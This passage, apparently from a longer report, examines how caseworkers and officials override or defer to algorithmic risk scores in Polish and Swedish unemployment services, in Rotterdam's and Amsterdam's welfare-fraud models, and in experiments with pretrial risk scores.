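The tool used 24 data points. Eight, such as age and education, were already in the job centre's system. The caseworker entered the rest during an interview, choosing from fixed lists of answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018). Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, and more points meant worse prospects. The software added up the points under two headings, distance from the labour market and readiness to work, and multiplied the totals by fixed coefficients. It then compared the results with set boundaries and recommended a profile.

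| Profile | Help available | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| I | Job placement, and some other services if justified | Ordinary |
| II | The full range, including training and subsidised jobs, if funds allowed | Strictest, with loss of all entitlements for not cooperating |
| III | No regular programmes, only special or outsourced ones that hardly existed | No duty to look for work |

People with the worst scores therefore got the least help. Officials who worked on the tool believed that many of these people had registered only to get health insurance.

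The ministry initially set the boundaries between profiles to place 20 percent of jobseekers in profile I, 60 percent in profile II and 20 percent in profile III. The actual shares were 2, 65 and 33 percent, according to HIIG. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the designers had fitted the formula to prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analyses, and that the data on jobseekers were unreliable.

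There is no way to tell how many overrides in Poland corrected a wrong profile, because the tool did not predict an event, such as finding work within six months, that could later be checked.

### How often Polish caseworkers disagreed

Caseworkers had the final say and had to justify their choice only when it differed from the recommendation. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that they corrected fewer than 4 percent of profiles. Some accounts give a figure below 1 percent, which may cover a different period.

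Deference explains part of this low rate. HIIG describes many caseworkers who let the computer decide. Others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to suit what the jobseeker wanted. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska likewise found that caseworkers were critical of the tool but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it without openly correcting it.

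The questionnaire made it easy for a caseworker to influence the profile before the tool calculated it, as Dutch officials once did, without recording an override. For example, it asked for a person's main reason for registering and allowed only one answer. Someone who wanted both a job and health insurance could truthfully have given either, but the ministry's manual treated only wanting help to find work as the right motive.

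The official rate is therefore a minimum for how often caseworkers disagreed with the tool. The hidden adjustments were not necessarily improvements, since giving a persuasive jobseeker the profile he wants may take a scarce training place from someone who needs it more.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute caseworkers' reluctance to override partly to circumstances such as electronic surveillance, local management and working conditions. *How Context Matters*, which also draws on the Polish case, argues that research on oversight has focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected such factors. If that is right, warning caseworkers about automation bias would not have raised the override rate much.

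The ministry's own changes affected more people than caseworkers' open corrections did. In 2015, without consulting parliament or the public, it adjusted the formula with the aim of putting 15, 70 and 15 percent of the unemployed in the three profiles. It expected this to change the profiles of more than 10 percent of them.

### How the Polish system ended

Caseworkers' objections did not end the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of programmes and gave them no right of appeal. The ministry kept the scoring secret until a court ruled that it was public information, in a case involving the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog organisation.

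Poland's ombudsman challenged the scheme in the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the tribunal ruled that a statute had to set out the types of data used for profiling, which appeared only in a minister's regulation. The government withdrew the tool the following year. GISWatch calls this a successful human rights intervention. But the tribunal ruled on procedural grounds and did not settle whether giving caseworkers the final say had protected anyone.

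### The Swedish score and its cutoffs

Sweden's tool does forecast an outcome, which makes its overrides easier to judge. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied the version that the public employment service used from 2020 until April 2023. The tool estimated each person's chance of finding work within six months without help, using 26 pieces of information, including age, education, country of birth, past unemployment and the median income in the person's postcode. It added the predicted probabilities of full-time and part-time work to give a score from 0 to 1.

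Caseworkers saw one of three recommendations but never the score. The recommendations were independent search, job search assistance from a private provider, and intensive support such as vocational training or a language course.

In 2022, a score below 0.2 always led to a recommendation of intensive support. Above that, the recommendation depended on how long the person had been unemployed. The tool recommended independent search for the first 250 days, a period shortened to 180 days on 8 September. After that period, the cutoff rose with the length of unemployment. The tool could therefore recommend independent search in the spring and job search assistance the following winter to a person whose score stayed at 0.4.

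The forecasts were fairly weak. The agency found that the tool classified 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification. The tool was trained on the agency's registers, but a manual check found that 20 to 25 percent of case files mentioned a new job or full-time studies missing from those registers.

### Unequal rules for overriding

Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to give someone job search assistance when the tool had not recommended it. The agency strongly advised against overriding a recommendation of job search assistance, and caseworkers who did so had to record a reason. They could choose freely between independent search and intensive support. The agency used the tool to steer how many people entered job search assistance, which may be why it required the committee's approval.

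The table covers 131,363 decisions, slightly more than Rambjer's main sample.

| Tool recommended | Independent search | Job search assistance | Intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

The columns show the caseworker's choice. No caseworker gave job search assistance against the recommendation. Having to record a reason deterred caseworkers much less, since they overrode 68 percent of recommendations for job search assistance.

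Rambjer counts an override only when the tool and the caseworker disagree about whether someone should look for work independently or enter any kind of programme. By this definition, the 892 caseworkers in the main sample overrode the tool in 13.5 percent of 130,705 decisions. They overrode 9.3 percent of its recommendations for independent search and 53.7 percent of its recommendations for a programme.

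The overall override rate is low mainly because the tool recommended independent search in 91 percent of cases. A caseworker who ignored the tool and left everyone to search alone would have had an override rate of about 9 percent. Agreement in 86.5 percent of cases is therefore poor evidence that caseworkers were following the tool.

The recommendation seems to have made no difference to caseworkers' decisions near the cutoff. It switches abruptly when the score crosses the cutoff, but the share of people whom caseworkers left to search for work alone changes smoothly. If caseworkers had been rubber-stamping, that share would have jumped too. The bail judges in Albright's study, by contrast, did respond to recommendations in marginal cases.

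### Whether caseworkers chose better than the score

Jobseekers booked a remote meeting without knowing who would take it, so which caseworker they got was largely random. Caseworkers therefore dealt with similar mixes of people, and Rambjer could attribute differences in results to the caseworkers' decisions.

Rambjer's main measure is the conditional employment rate, the share of people left to search alone who found full-time work within six months. Caseworkers who are good at spotting who can manage without help should have a high rate. Those who leave fewer people to search alone can also be choosier about them, so Rambjer compares each caseworker with the tool at the same share. If a caseworker left 87 percent to search alone, Rambjer compares that group with the 87 percent whom the tool ranked highest.

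Some of those high-ranking people went into programmes, so Rambjer handles the selective labels problem by adapting the method that Angelova and colleagues used for bail judges. Among people above a given score, some caseworkers left many more to search alone than others did. Rambjer fits a line through the caseworkers' results and extends it to the point where 100 percent search alone, to estimate the employment rate if everyone above that score had done so.

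The caseworkers' conditional employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than the tool's would have been, and only 20 percent of caseworkers beat the tool. On average, caseworkers beat chance by 0.5 points, while the tool would have beaten it by 1.8. Some of the tool's weakness came from the changing cutoffs, which moved help towards people who had already been unemployed for a long time. Ranking people by score alone would have beaten chance by 2.8 points, and fewer than 5 percent of caseworkers would have done better than that.

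The true gap between caseworkers and the tool may be larger. The agency's data do not record the caseworker's decision directly, so Rambjer infers it largely from whether the person started a programme within three months. Someone who found a job before a course began can therefore count as a person the caseworker correctly left to search alone.

### Helping those most at risk or those who gain most

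A lower conditional employment rate does not prove that the overrides were mistakes. The agency wants to help the people most at risk of long-term unemployment, but it also wants to raise employment overall, and these goals can conflict. Rambjer represents the value of giving someone a programme place as

value = α × (1 − y₀) + (1 − α) × (y₁ − y₀).

Here y₀ is the person's chance of finding work without the programme, y₁ is the chance with it, and α is the weight, from 0 to 1, on helping those at risk.

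Suppose two candidates compete for one place on a programme. The first has a 20 percent chance of finding work without the programme and 25 percent with it. The second has a 50 percent chance without it and 70 percent with it. The tool uses only y₀, so it recommends the first candidate, even though the programme would raise the first candidate's chances by 5 percentage points and the second's by 20. With these invented numbers, the first candidate is the better choice only if α is above one third.

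Ranking people by risk is sure to be the best way to allocate places on a programme only if the programme's benefit falls steadily as people's prospects improve. The equivalent condition holds almost automatically in bail decisions, because detention prevents the most misconduct among the defendants most likely to commit it. It may not hold for training courses, so a caseworker who overrides the tool by giving a place to a lower-ranked candidate may be right.

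Caseworkers who overrode the algorithm more often had fewer clients in work, which suggests they were not good at judging when to override it. Compared with never overriding, overriding at the average rate reduced full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. The estimate for 12 months was smaller and could easily be due to chance. Some of these overrides could still prove worthwhile, because people search less for work while they are on a programme, and training may take more than a year to help them find it.

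Rambjer concludes that caseworkers probably tried to put benefit ahead of need but failed to identify who would benefit. The reasons they recorded suggest a more mundane explanation for some of the overrides. The table below lists the main reasons they gave for leaving someone to search alone when the tool had recommended job search assistance. The last column shows the difference, in percentage points, between these people's employment rate within six months and the rate expected from random choice.

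| Reason | Cases | Difference in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job or will soon start one | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 |
| On the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 |
| Already getting help from a body run by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 |
| Declined the offer | 195 | −32.0 |

About three quarters of these overrides applied the agency's eligibility guidelines, which exclude people with a job lined up, board members and those already getting help elsewhere. The tool's inputs covered none of this. Leaving a board member to search alone lowers the caseworker's conditional employment rate, even though the guidelines called for it. Letting jobseekers refuse the programme is harder to defend, because caseworkers could insist on it and those who refused did worst.

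When caseworkers predicted that someone would find work without help, they were right more often than chance. This suggests they had some skill at forecasting, although people unemployed long enough to qualify for job search assistance may not be comparable with everyone else.

Eligibility explains only some of the overrides. In most, caseworkers put someone into a programme when the tool had recommended independent search, and they did not have to give reasons for doing so.

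Overrides also offset a disparity between groups in the tool's scores, as in Allegheny County. The tool recommended programmes for 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of natives, a larger difference than Rambjer thinks their prospects justified. Caseworkers assigned 15.3 percent of immigrants and 12.7 percent of natives to programmes. But the gap narrowed mostly because they sent more natives, and more overriding was associated with lower employment among natives and no clear change among immigrants.

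In April 2023 the agency introduced a new model, which classifies 74.9 percent of outcomes correctly and lists the factors that mattered most for each prediction. Caseworkers can now make any override without a committee's approval. Rambjer's results come from 2022, so they do not show whether the explanations or the extra freedom have improved caseworkers' decisions.

### Ignored advice and private information

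A tool could predict how much each programme would help a person instead of predicting that person's risk. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, tested such a tool in Swiss employment offices. It forecast how each jobseeker would do on each programme and suggested the best one. Half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices, chosen at random, were given the system and kept full discretion. They largely ignored it, so the trial could not show whether the advice was good. Behncke and colleagues conclude that caseworkers need stronger incentives to comply, which makes sense only if the advice is better than the caseworkers' own judgement.

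Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024), in *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, found that counsellors in Flanders appeared to have valuable private information about people's prospects beyond the risk score. The Swedish caseworkers may have had less such information, since they met each jobseeker remotely and usually only once.

In Portugal, counsellors also used a risk score to choose support for jobseekers. In *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020) studied how attached or detached the counsellors felt with respect to the resulting decisions. They describe the counsellors' relationship with the tool as complicated, in ways that an override rate alone would not capture.

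### When a prediction becomes a target

A second Swiss experiment found that predictions can change what caseworkers do even without a recommendation. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 3,183 jobseekers and 86 caseworkers in the canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014. An algorithm predicted how long each person would be unemployed. Caseworkers first gave their own estimate, then saw the algorithm's prediction for a randomly chosen half of their clients.

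The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long-term unemployment. Instead, caseworkers became more likely to arrange an early second meeting with people predicted to be unemployed for only a short time. These people left unemployment faster than similar people in the control group, and there was no sign that they earned less afterwards.

Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers were trying to avoid blame. A short prediction sets a target that the caseworker can miss. If the algorithm predicts 60 days and the person is still unemployed after 150, a supervisor may suspect the caseworker of doing too little. If it predicts 200 days, the same 150 days looks like a success. This differs from Albright's explanation for bail judges, which was that a recommendation protects them from blame. A preference for easy cases is a less likely explanation, because when caseworkers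 had no prediction, they did not hold more early meetings with the people they themselves expected to find work quickly.

The explanation fits the results, especially since the extra meetings were concentrated in cases where the caseworker also expected a short spell and could hope to meet the target. But the experiment did not test the explanation directly, because it did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions. Caseworkers may also have believed that early meetings would most help people close to finding a job, and Arni and Körtner had no data on such beliefs.

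The algorithm was also very inaccurate. Its predictions explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3 percent. The people who got the extra meetings were therefore probably not much more employable than the rest. The experiment provides stronger evidence that caseworkers respond to favourable predictions than that the people who were hardest to place in work lost out.

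## Dutch welfare-fraud scores and the investigations that follow

Dutch cities have used risk scores to choose which welfare claimants to investigate for fraud or mistakes. A score can be the reason for an investigation without any allegation, so the person is already under suspicion when an official first contacts them. In Allegheny County, by contrast, a call screener handling a report about a child starts with an allegation and can compare the score with it.

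An official who thinks a fraud score is wrong can drop the case before contacting the person. An investigator who finds no fraud also corrects the score, but only after the person has handed over bank statements or let officials search the bedroom. The tool could therefore do a good deal of harm even if investigators eventually corrected every wrong score.

### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam has about 30,000 people on welfare. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked them with a machine-learning model it had built with help from the consulting firm Accenture. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom working with the magazine WIRED, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries to find out how such systems work. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over its model. It also accidentally released the training data in the code of a file of charts.

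The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, past relationships and command of Dutch. It ran them through 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions and each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. The combined result was a score between 0 and 1.

On average, the city selected the 1,000 highest-scoring people for investigation each year. Lighthouse Reports also writes that the city referred the top 10 percent, which would be about 3,000 people, so one of the figures may describe a wider group that staff chose from. The city also investigated random samples of people and ran "theme" investigations of particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood.

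In some investigations, officials only checked documents. In others, they visited the home and reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. Small errors could lead to reduced benefits, a large repayment or the loss of all benefits. Kersing (2026), in *The Digital Welfare State*, quotes a recipient, Mrs. Ceylan, who told a Rotterdam council committee in 2021 that three officials at a time would storm into a home and turn everything upside down, including the laundry basket. Her account illustrates what a wrongly flagged recipient could go through, though it does not show that the model had selected anyone she described.

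### Caseworkers' notes as evidence

Caseworkers influenced the scores before an investigator opened a file, because the inputs included their subjective assessments of a person, such as comments on physical appearance and attitude, and estimates of how long the person would need to find a job.

Leaving a comment field empty could also affect the score. Caseworkers were less likely to fill in fields such as "attitude" for people who spoke little Dutch, and for one of the profiles that Lighthouse tested, leaving these fields empty slightly raised the score. A caseworker who wrote nothing because the conversation had been difficult could therefore have unknowingly made an investigation more likely. The Danish caseworkers who kept their labels for clients out of the file had worried that outsiders would misread them, and the use of caseworkers' entries in a fraud model is a good example of that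 danger.

An investigator could not easily use such a note to check the score either. If a caseworker's poor opinion of someone had helped produce a high score, that opinion might then seem to confirm the score.

Lighthouse tested the model by copying the data, changing one characteristic for everyone and comparing the results. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as otherwise identical people with good Dutch. The profile of a mother with a migrant background was more than five times as likely to be in that group as the profile of a single Dutch man.

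These tests show how the model treated people, but not whether it was wrong about them. Lighthouse did not have the results of the investigations, so it could not check whether groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores. This effect is suspect because the training data included only 52 people under 27. That was 0.4 percent of the data, while people under 27 made up about 7 percent of the city's welfare recipients.

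### How often Rotterdam found something

When Rotterdam investigated people at random, it found some breach of the rules in about 21 percent of cases. That figure includes unintentional mistakes, so it is not a fraud rate. According to the city's internal evaluation, the model performed 50 percent better than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that found a breach, the rate among people the model selected would have been about 32 percent.

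Investigating 1,000 people selected by the model would then have uncovered 315 breaches, compared with 210 from a random draw. The other 685 people would have been investigated needlessly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for Lighthouse, called it "essentially random guessing". That is too harsh if the 50 percent figure is right, because the city would have needed to investigate 1,500 people at random to find as many breaches. However, the model concentrated the burden of investigation on young people, mothers and people with poor Dutch, whereas a random draw would have spread it evenly.

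Rotterdam defended the score partly as a way to protect welfare recipients. The law requires them to report changes in their income or living situation. The city argued that finding an unreported change early leaves the recipient with a smaller debt, and sometimes reveals that they have been getting too little. This is a sensible reason to check people's circumstances, but the city could also do so by writing to ask whether anything has changed, which would not treat them as suspects.

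### Why Rotterdam stopped

*Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), reports that nobody could trace the ethical choices behind the model, and that residents could not find out what part it had played in their invitation to an investigation. The auditors also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy for other characteristics, and said that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than older methods. According to a 2021 letter from the trade union federation FNV, the auditors had found no documentation of how the model worked.

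The model's code included a test for whether it flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that staff had not used the test. Later internal checks found bias. Rotterdam changed the selection of inputs four times but failed to remove the bias, and it suspended the model in 2021.

Rotterdam's city government told its council that it had last used the model in 2021, although some accounts, including *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, give 2023 as the end date and credit the journalists. The city had also paused work on a successor by the summer of 2023, and press coverage that spring may have contributed to the pause.

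Van Schie and her colleagues argue that the city could have identified the model's biases before using it, by examining its categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. This seems right for the roughly 20 inputs that measured some aspect of language, because the city could have seen without a trained model that they would affect migrants most.

### Amsterdam tries to do better

Amsterdam began designing its own tool, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid other agencies' mistakes. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, follows the project from its first plans to its end.

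Smart Check assessed people applying for welfare rather than those already receiving it. In the existing process, a caseworker reviewed each application and sent suspicious ones to the investigations department. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator. The city wanted a model to take over the first screening so that investigators would examine fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

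The model used 15 pieces of information, such as a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. The city chose a type of model that shows which items raised a score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. A score above 0.56 meant the application was "investigation-worthy".

A council of welfare recipients and their advocates opposed the project, arguing that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed some inputs, including age, but carried on. In March 2022 the council called for the experiment to stop.

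### What the bias tests measured

The city tried the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022. Staff rechecked the flagged applications, without any consequences for the applicants, and a flag counted as wrong if they saw no need for an investigation. Lighthouse Reports' results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants look quite different depending on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
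|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants not needing investigation who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Under the model, non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, while Dutch applicants fared worse on the fourth, the share of flags that were wrong. If the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, no ordinary model can produce equal results for them on all four measures.

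Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were wrongly flagged almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men more often than women.

To correct the gap between nationalities, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigating, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the reverse among applications that had not needed investigating. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western applicants' circumstances and problems with an application.

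It almost eliminated the gap on the test data. But the difference in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee fair treatment of, say, migrant women in particular postcodes.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which is unusual. They showed the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In internal tests, the reweighted model was 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers, and the city decided to try it on live applications.

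### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry sets out what staff did with the result:

1. An enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application was really worth investigating, and passed it back for normal processing if not.
2. If it was, another enforcement officer investigated and advised on the outcome.
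3. A caseworker in the income department made the final decision.

Caseworkers handled the unflagged applications and could still refer one for investigation. Staff could also stop a wrong flag before an investigation began. They had training and written instructions on how to avoid trusting the model too much. On paper, these were better conditions for overriding a score than in most of the cases described so far.

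The joint investigation found that the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and was no better at finding the ones that deserved a closer look. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the journalists' account. The two may use different baselines, since a model can flag more people in total and still be wrong about a smaller share of those it flags, but the journalists found hardly any improvement in that share either.

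It is also unclear what the model was compared with. The joint article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse's methodology states that a direct comparison was impossible because the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. The two accounts may differ because people did review the applications, according to the register, but only after the model had sorted them. Caseworkers therefore made no independent selection to compare with the model's, and any comparison had to rely on earlier applications.

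The way errors were measured also had a weakness. A flag counted as wrong when staff decided that the application did not merit investigation, a judgment that the city admitted involved subjective interpretation. The model's measured error rate therefore depended on how willing staff were to disagree with it. If an officer rubber-stamped a bad flag, it would count as correct. If officers dismissed flags more readily for Dutch applicants than for others, the model would seem biased against Dutch applicants. The reported bias may still be real, but the figures cannot be used to separate the model's errors from the reviewers' habits.

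More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent. The model therefore scored ordinary applicants too high and flagged too many of them. Lighthouse points out that the city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though with 1,600 applications divided into groups, chance may have played some part.

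### The decision to end it

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city council agreed the following April. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consulting firm Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted another year or so of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping the pilot was also a choice, because it returned the work to caseworkers whom the city's analysis had found to be biased. His objection is strong because the city held the model to a standard that its staff had not met, and then repeatedly postponed a promised report on staff bias.

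There are still reasons to treat the model differently from caseworkers. Caseworkers' errors vary from person to person, and a colleague may notice them, while a model repeats the same error in every application. The pilot also gave no clear sign that the model would find more problems, which could have offset its faults. De Zwart's advice to the city rested on the risk of automating unequal treatment and the lack of proof that the tool was useful enough to justify that risk.

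### A file without a reason

Smart Check at least showed staff why it had flagged an application, unlike the national tax authority's model for childcare benefits. That model sent high-risk applications to an official for manual review without showing what had made the score high. The official could ask the parents for more documents, but could not check the reason for the suspicion without knowing what it was.

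The official also had little discretion over what happened next. For years the authority read the law to mean that parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Almost any family's paperwork has a gap, so a thorough review could leave parents with a large debt even if they had been flagged for no good reason. The authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. How much the model contributed is uncertain, because it was one of several ways of selecting parents, but Amnesty International (2023) concludes that it did contribute to the scandal.

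The problem extends beyond childcare benefits. In an interview with Werkend NL (2022), a researcher named Fest said that officials who work with fraud-detection systems often do not know why the system has selected someone. Fest argued that officials also made mistakes when they chose whom to investigate themselves, but the person affected could offer a defence or explain the situation further.

### Whom the score missed

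An agency that investigates only flagged people learns how often its flags are right, but not how many other people broke the rules. Rotterdam's random sample makes it possible to estimate that number. If 21 percent of 30,000 recipients had broken some rule, that is 6,300 people. An annual selection of 1,000 that found 315 of them would have missed about 95 percent, which the agency could not tell from its hit rate of 32 percent.

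The gap matters more when the agency uses the results to train the next model. Rotterdam retrained its model every year on people it had already investigated, many of them after an anonymous tip or as part of a theme investigation. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with a fifth of those chosen at random. In an example from Lighthouse, tips uncover breaches more often than theme investigations do. If tips also concern women more often, the model will associate women with breaking the rules, even if men break them just as much.

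Human selection can add to the bias in a score instead of correcting it. The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, paid a higher grant to students who lived away from their parents, and checked whether they did. Its risk profile gave higher scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those living close to their parents. Staff then chose which high-scoring students to visit at home. The checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background, and in 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination.

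The effects of such steps multiply. In an invented example, a profile is twice as likely to flag students from one group, and staff are twice as likely to choose a flagged student from that group for a visit, so students in the group are four times as likely to get a visit. If visitors are also 1.5 times as likely to conclude that a student from the group is cheating, the group has six times as many findings against it per student, even if both groups cheat equally often. None of the officials would need to be more than moderately biased, and each could point to the previous step as a reason for suspicion.

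### Whether a flag makes investigators search harder

Investigators may search a file more carefully if they know it was flagged as high-risk. Suppose a score is worthless, and 200 of every 1,000 people have broken a rule whether or not it flags them. Investigators search 1,000 flagged files thoroughly and find 180 of the 200 rule-breakers. They check 1,000 randomly chosen files more quickly and find 100. The score would then look 80 percent better than random selection, and a model trained on the results would treat the characteristics of flagged people as signs of fraud.

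Allegheny County avoids this by not showing investigators the score, and investigators in Grimon and Mills's Colorado trial did not normally see it either. But a fraud investigator who receives a file from the risk model can tell that the score was high.

Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025), in *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, interviewed staff at 11 Dutch public bodies about their tools for selecting cases. Many said that a flag does not affect how an official handles a file, partly because so many steps separate the selection from the final decision. The researchers did not observe this work, so the claim rests on what the agencies reported. Having many steps also offers little protection if officials know at each one that the person was flagged.

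Other agencies took the risk more seriously. One added randomly chosen people to its list and did not tell its advisers the scores or who had been chosen at random. An interviewee at another agency explained that staff who see only offenders start to believe that people in general are inclined to offend. Random cases correct that impression and help the agency find offenders its score missed. The drawback is that some people are checked even though nothing in their file gave a reason for it.

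Hiding the score prevents the reason for a person's selection from prejudicing the official, but the official then cannot notice if that reason is mistaken. Hiding it makes most sense when the official has to establish facts independently, such as whether someone lives at an address. An official who has to decide whether to investigate at all, as in the first step of the Amsterdam pilot, needs to see the reason. The distinction also matters legally, since the Dutch data protection authority expects meaningful human involvement before a selection has consequences for anyone.

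### The position in 2026

Neither city has resumed using its model. The national register lists Smart Check as out of use, and Bodaar said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Rotterdam's Court of Audit has published a second report on the city's algorithms. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI* describes this report as considerably milder than the first.

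Automated selection continues elsewhere, mostly in simpler forms. The Algorithm Register's *Filtering on signal ability enforcement income support* entry, last updated in 2024, describes a filter that Groningen uses to choose which welfare recipients to investigate, based on information about their assets. An official who receives such a file can at least see that the question is whether the person's assets exceed the legal limit.

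Of the 50 public service providers that answered Drouen and colleagues' question about use, 22 percent used automated risk selection and 10 percent did not know whether they did. Most of the tools were simple decision trees. Most of the agencies interviewed did not routinely check whether their selection rules discriminated in practice, and many were still listing their tools. One agency, whose staff had previously followed a fixed series of steps after a flag, had recently given them more discretion over what to do. Another had started hiring people with more education for these decisions, so that they would be readier to think for themselves.

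## Experiments on whether reviewers correct a score's errors

Agencies' own records rarely show whether an override was right. In an experiment, researchers can use old cases with known outcomes and choose at random which participants see the score. But the participants are often not officials, and their answers have no consequences for anyone.

### Lay people and a pretrial score

For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 American defendants whom courts had released before trial, and estimated, to the nearest 10 percent, the chance that each had been arrested again or had missed a court date. One group saw only the profiles, while the other also saw the prediction of a model that Green and Chen had trained on similar cases. The model was about as accurate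 as the tools American courts use.

Participants earned more if they predicted well, according to this formula:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)².

The outcome is 1 if the defendant was arrested or missed court, and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 0 percent earns 1 if neither happened and nothing if either did, while a prediction of 50 percent earns 0.75 regardless of the outcome.

| | People without the score | People with the score | The model alone |
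|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate, with a 50 percent cut-off | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

Seeing the score closed about 59 percent of the gap in average reward between unaided people and the model. But participants would have done better on average by always copying the score. They matched it in 41 percent of their predictions, went higher in 27 percent and went lower in 32 percent. Over their 25 cases, 24 percent of participants did better than the model and 64 percent did worse.

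This result is weaker evidence against human reviewers than it seems, because participants had almost no information that the model lacked. The profiles contained the model's five inputs (age, type of offence, past arrests, past convictions and past failures to appear) plus race and gender. A screener in Allegheny County, by contrast, had also heard the caller. The experiment tested whether people can improve on a model by reconsidering the same facts, and it would have been surprising if they could.

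### Whether people knew when to trust the score

At the end, participants rated their own confidence and the model's accuracy. More confident participants had made worse predictions. Participants' ratings of the model were unrelated to how well it had done on the cases they saw, although its average reward ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across participants.

The second result is partly due to the design, because participants were not told what had happened to the defendants. Even with that information, they could have learned little about a forecast's accuracy from one case. If the model gives a defendant a 30 percent risk and he misses court, the prediction receives a low reward, but 30 percent may still have been correct. Reviewers can sometimes correct errors caused by wrong inputs, such as the missing family histories in Allegheny County, but not those caused by chance.

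The result on confidence is more worrying for an agency that relies on staff to override the tool when they feel sure, but it held up only partly in a larger experiment that Green and Chen ran the following year. That experiment tested ten combinations of task and way of presenting the score. Confident people made worse predictions in two of them, and confidence was unrelated to performance in the other eight.

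### How race affected departures from the score

Green and Chen measured how far the score moved people's predictions:

influence = (average with the score − average without it) ÷ (score − average without it).

If people who don't see the model's prediction estimate a defendant's risk at 30 percent, the model predicts 50 percent, and people who see the prediction estimate 42 percent, the influence is 0.6, because 42 is 60 percent of the way from 30 to 50. The average influence among participants was 0.61, so they gave the prediction somewhat more weight than their own judgement.

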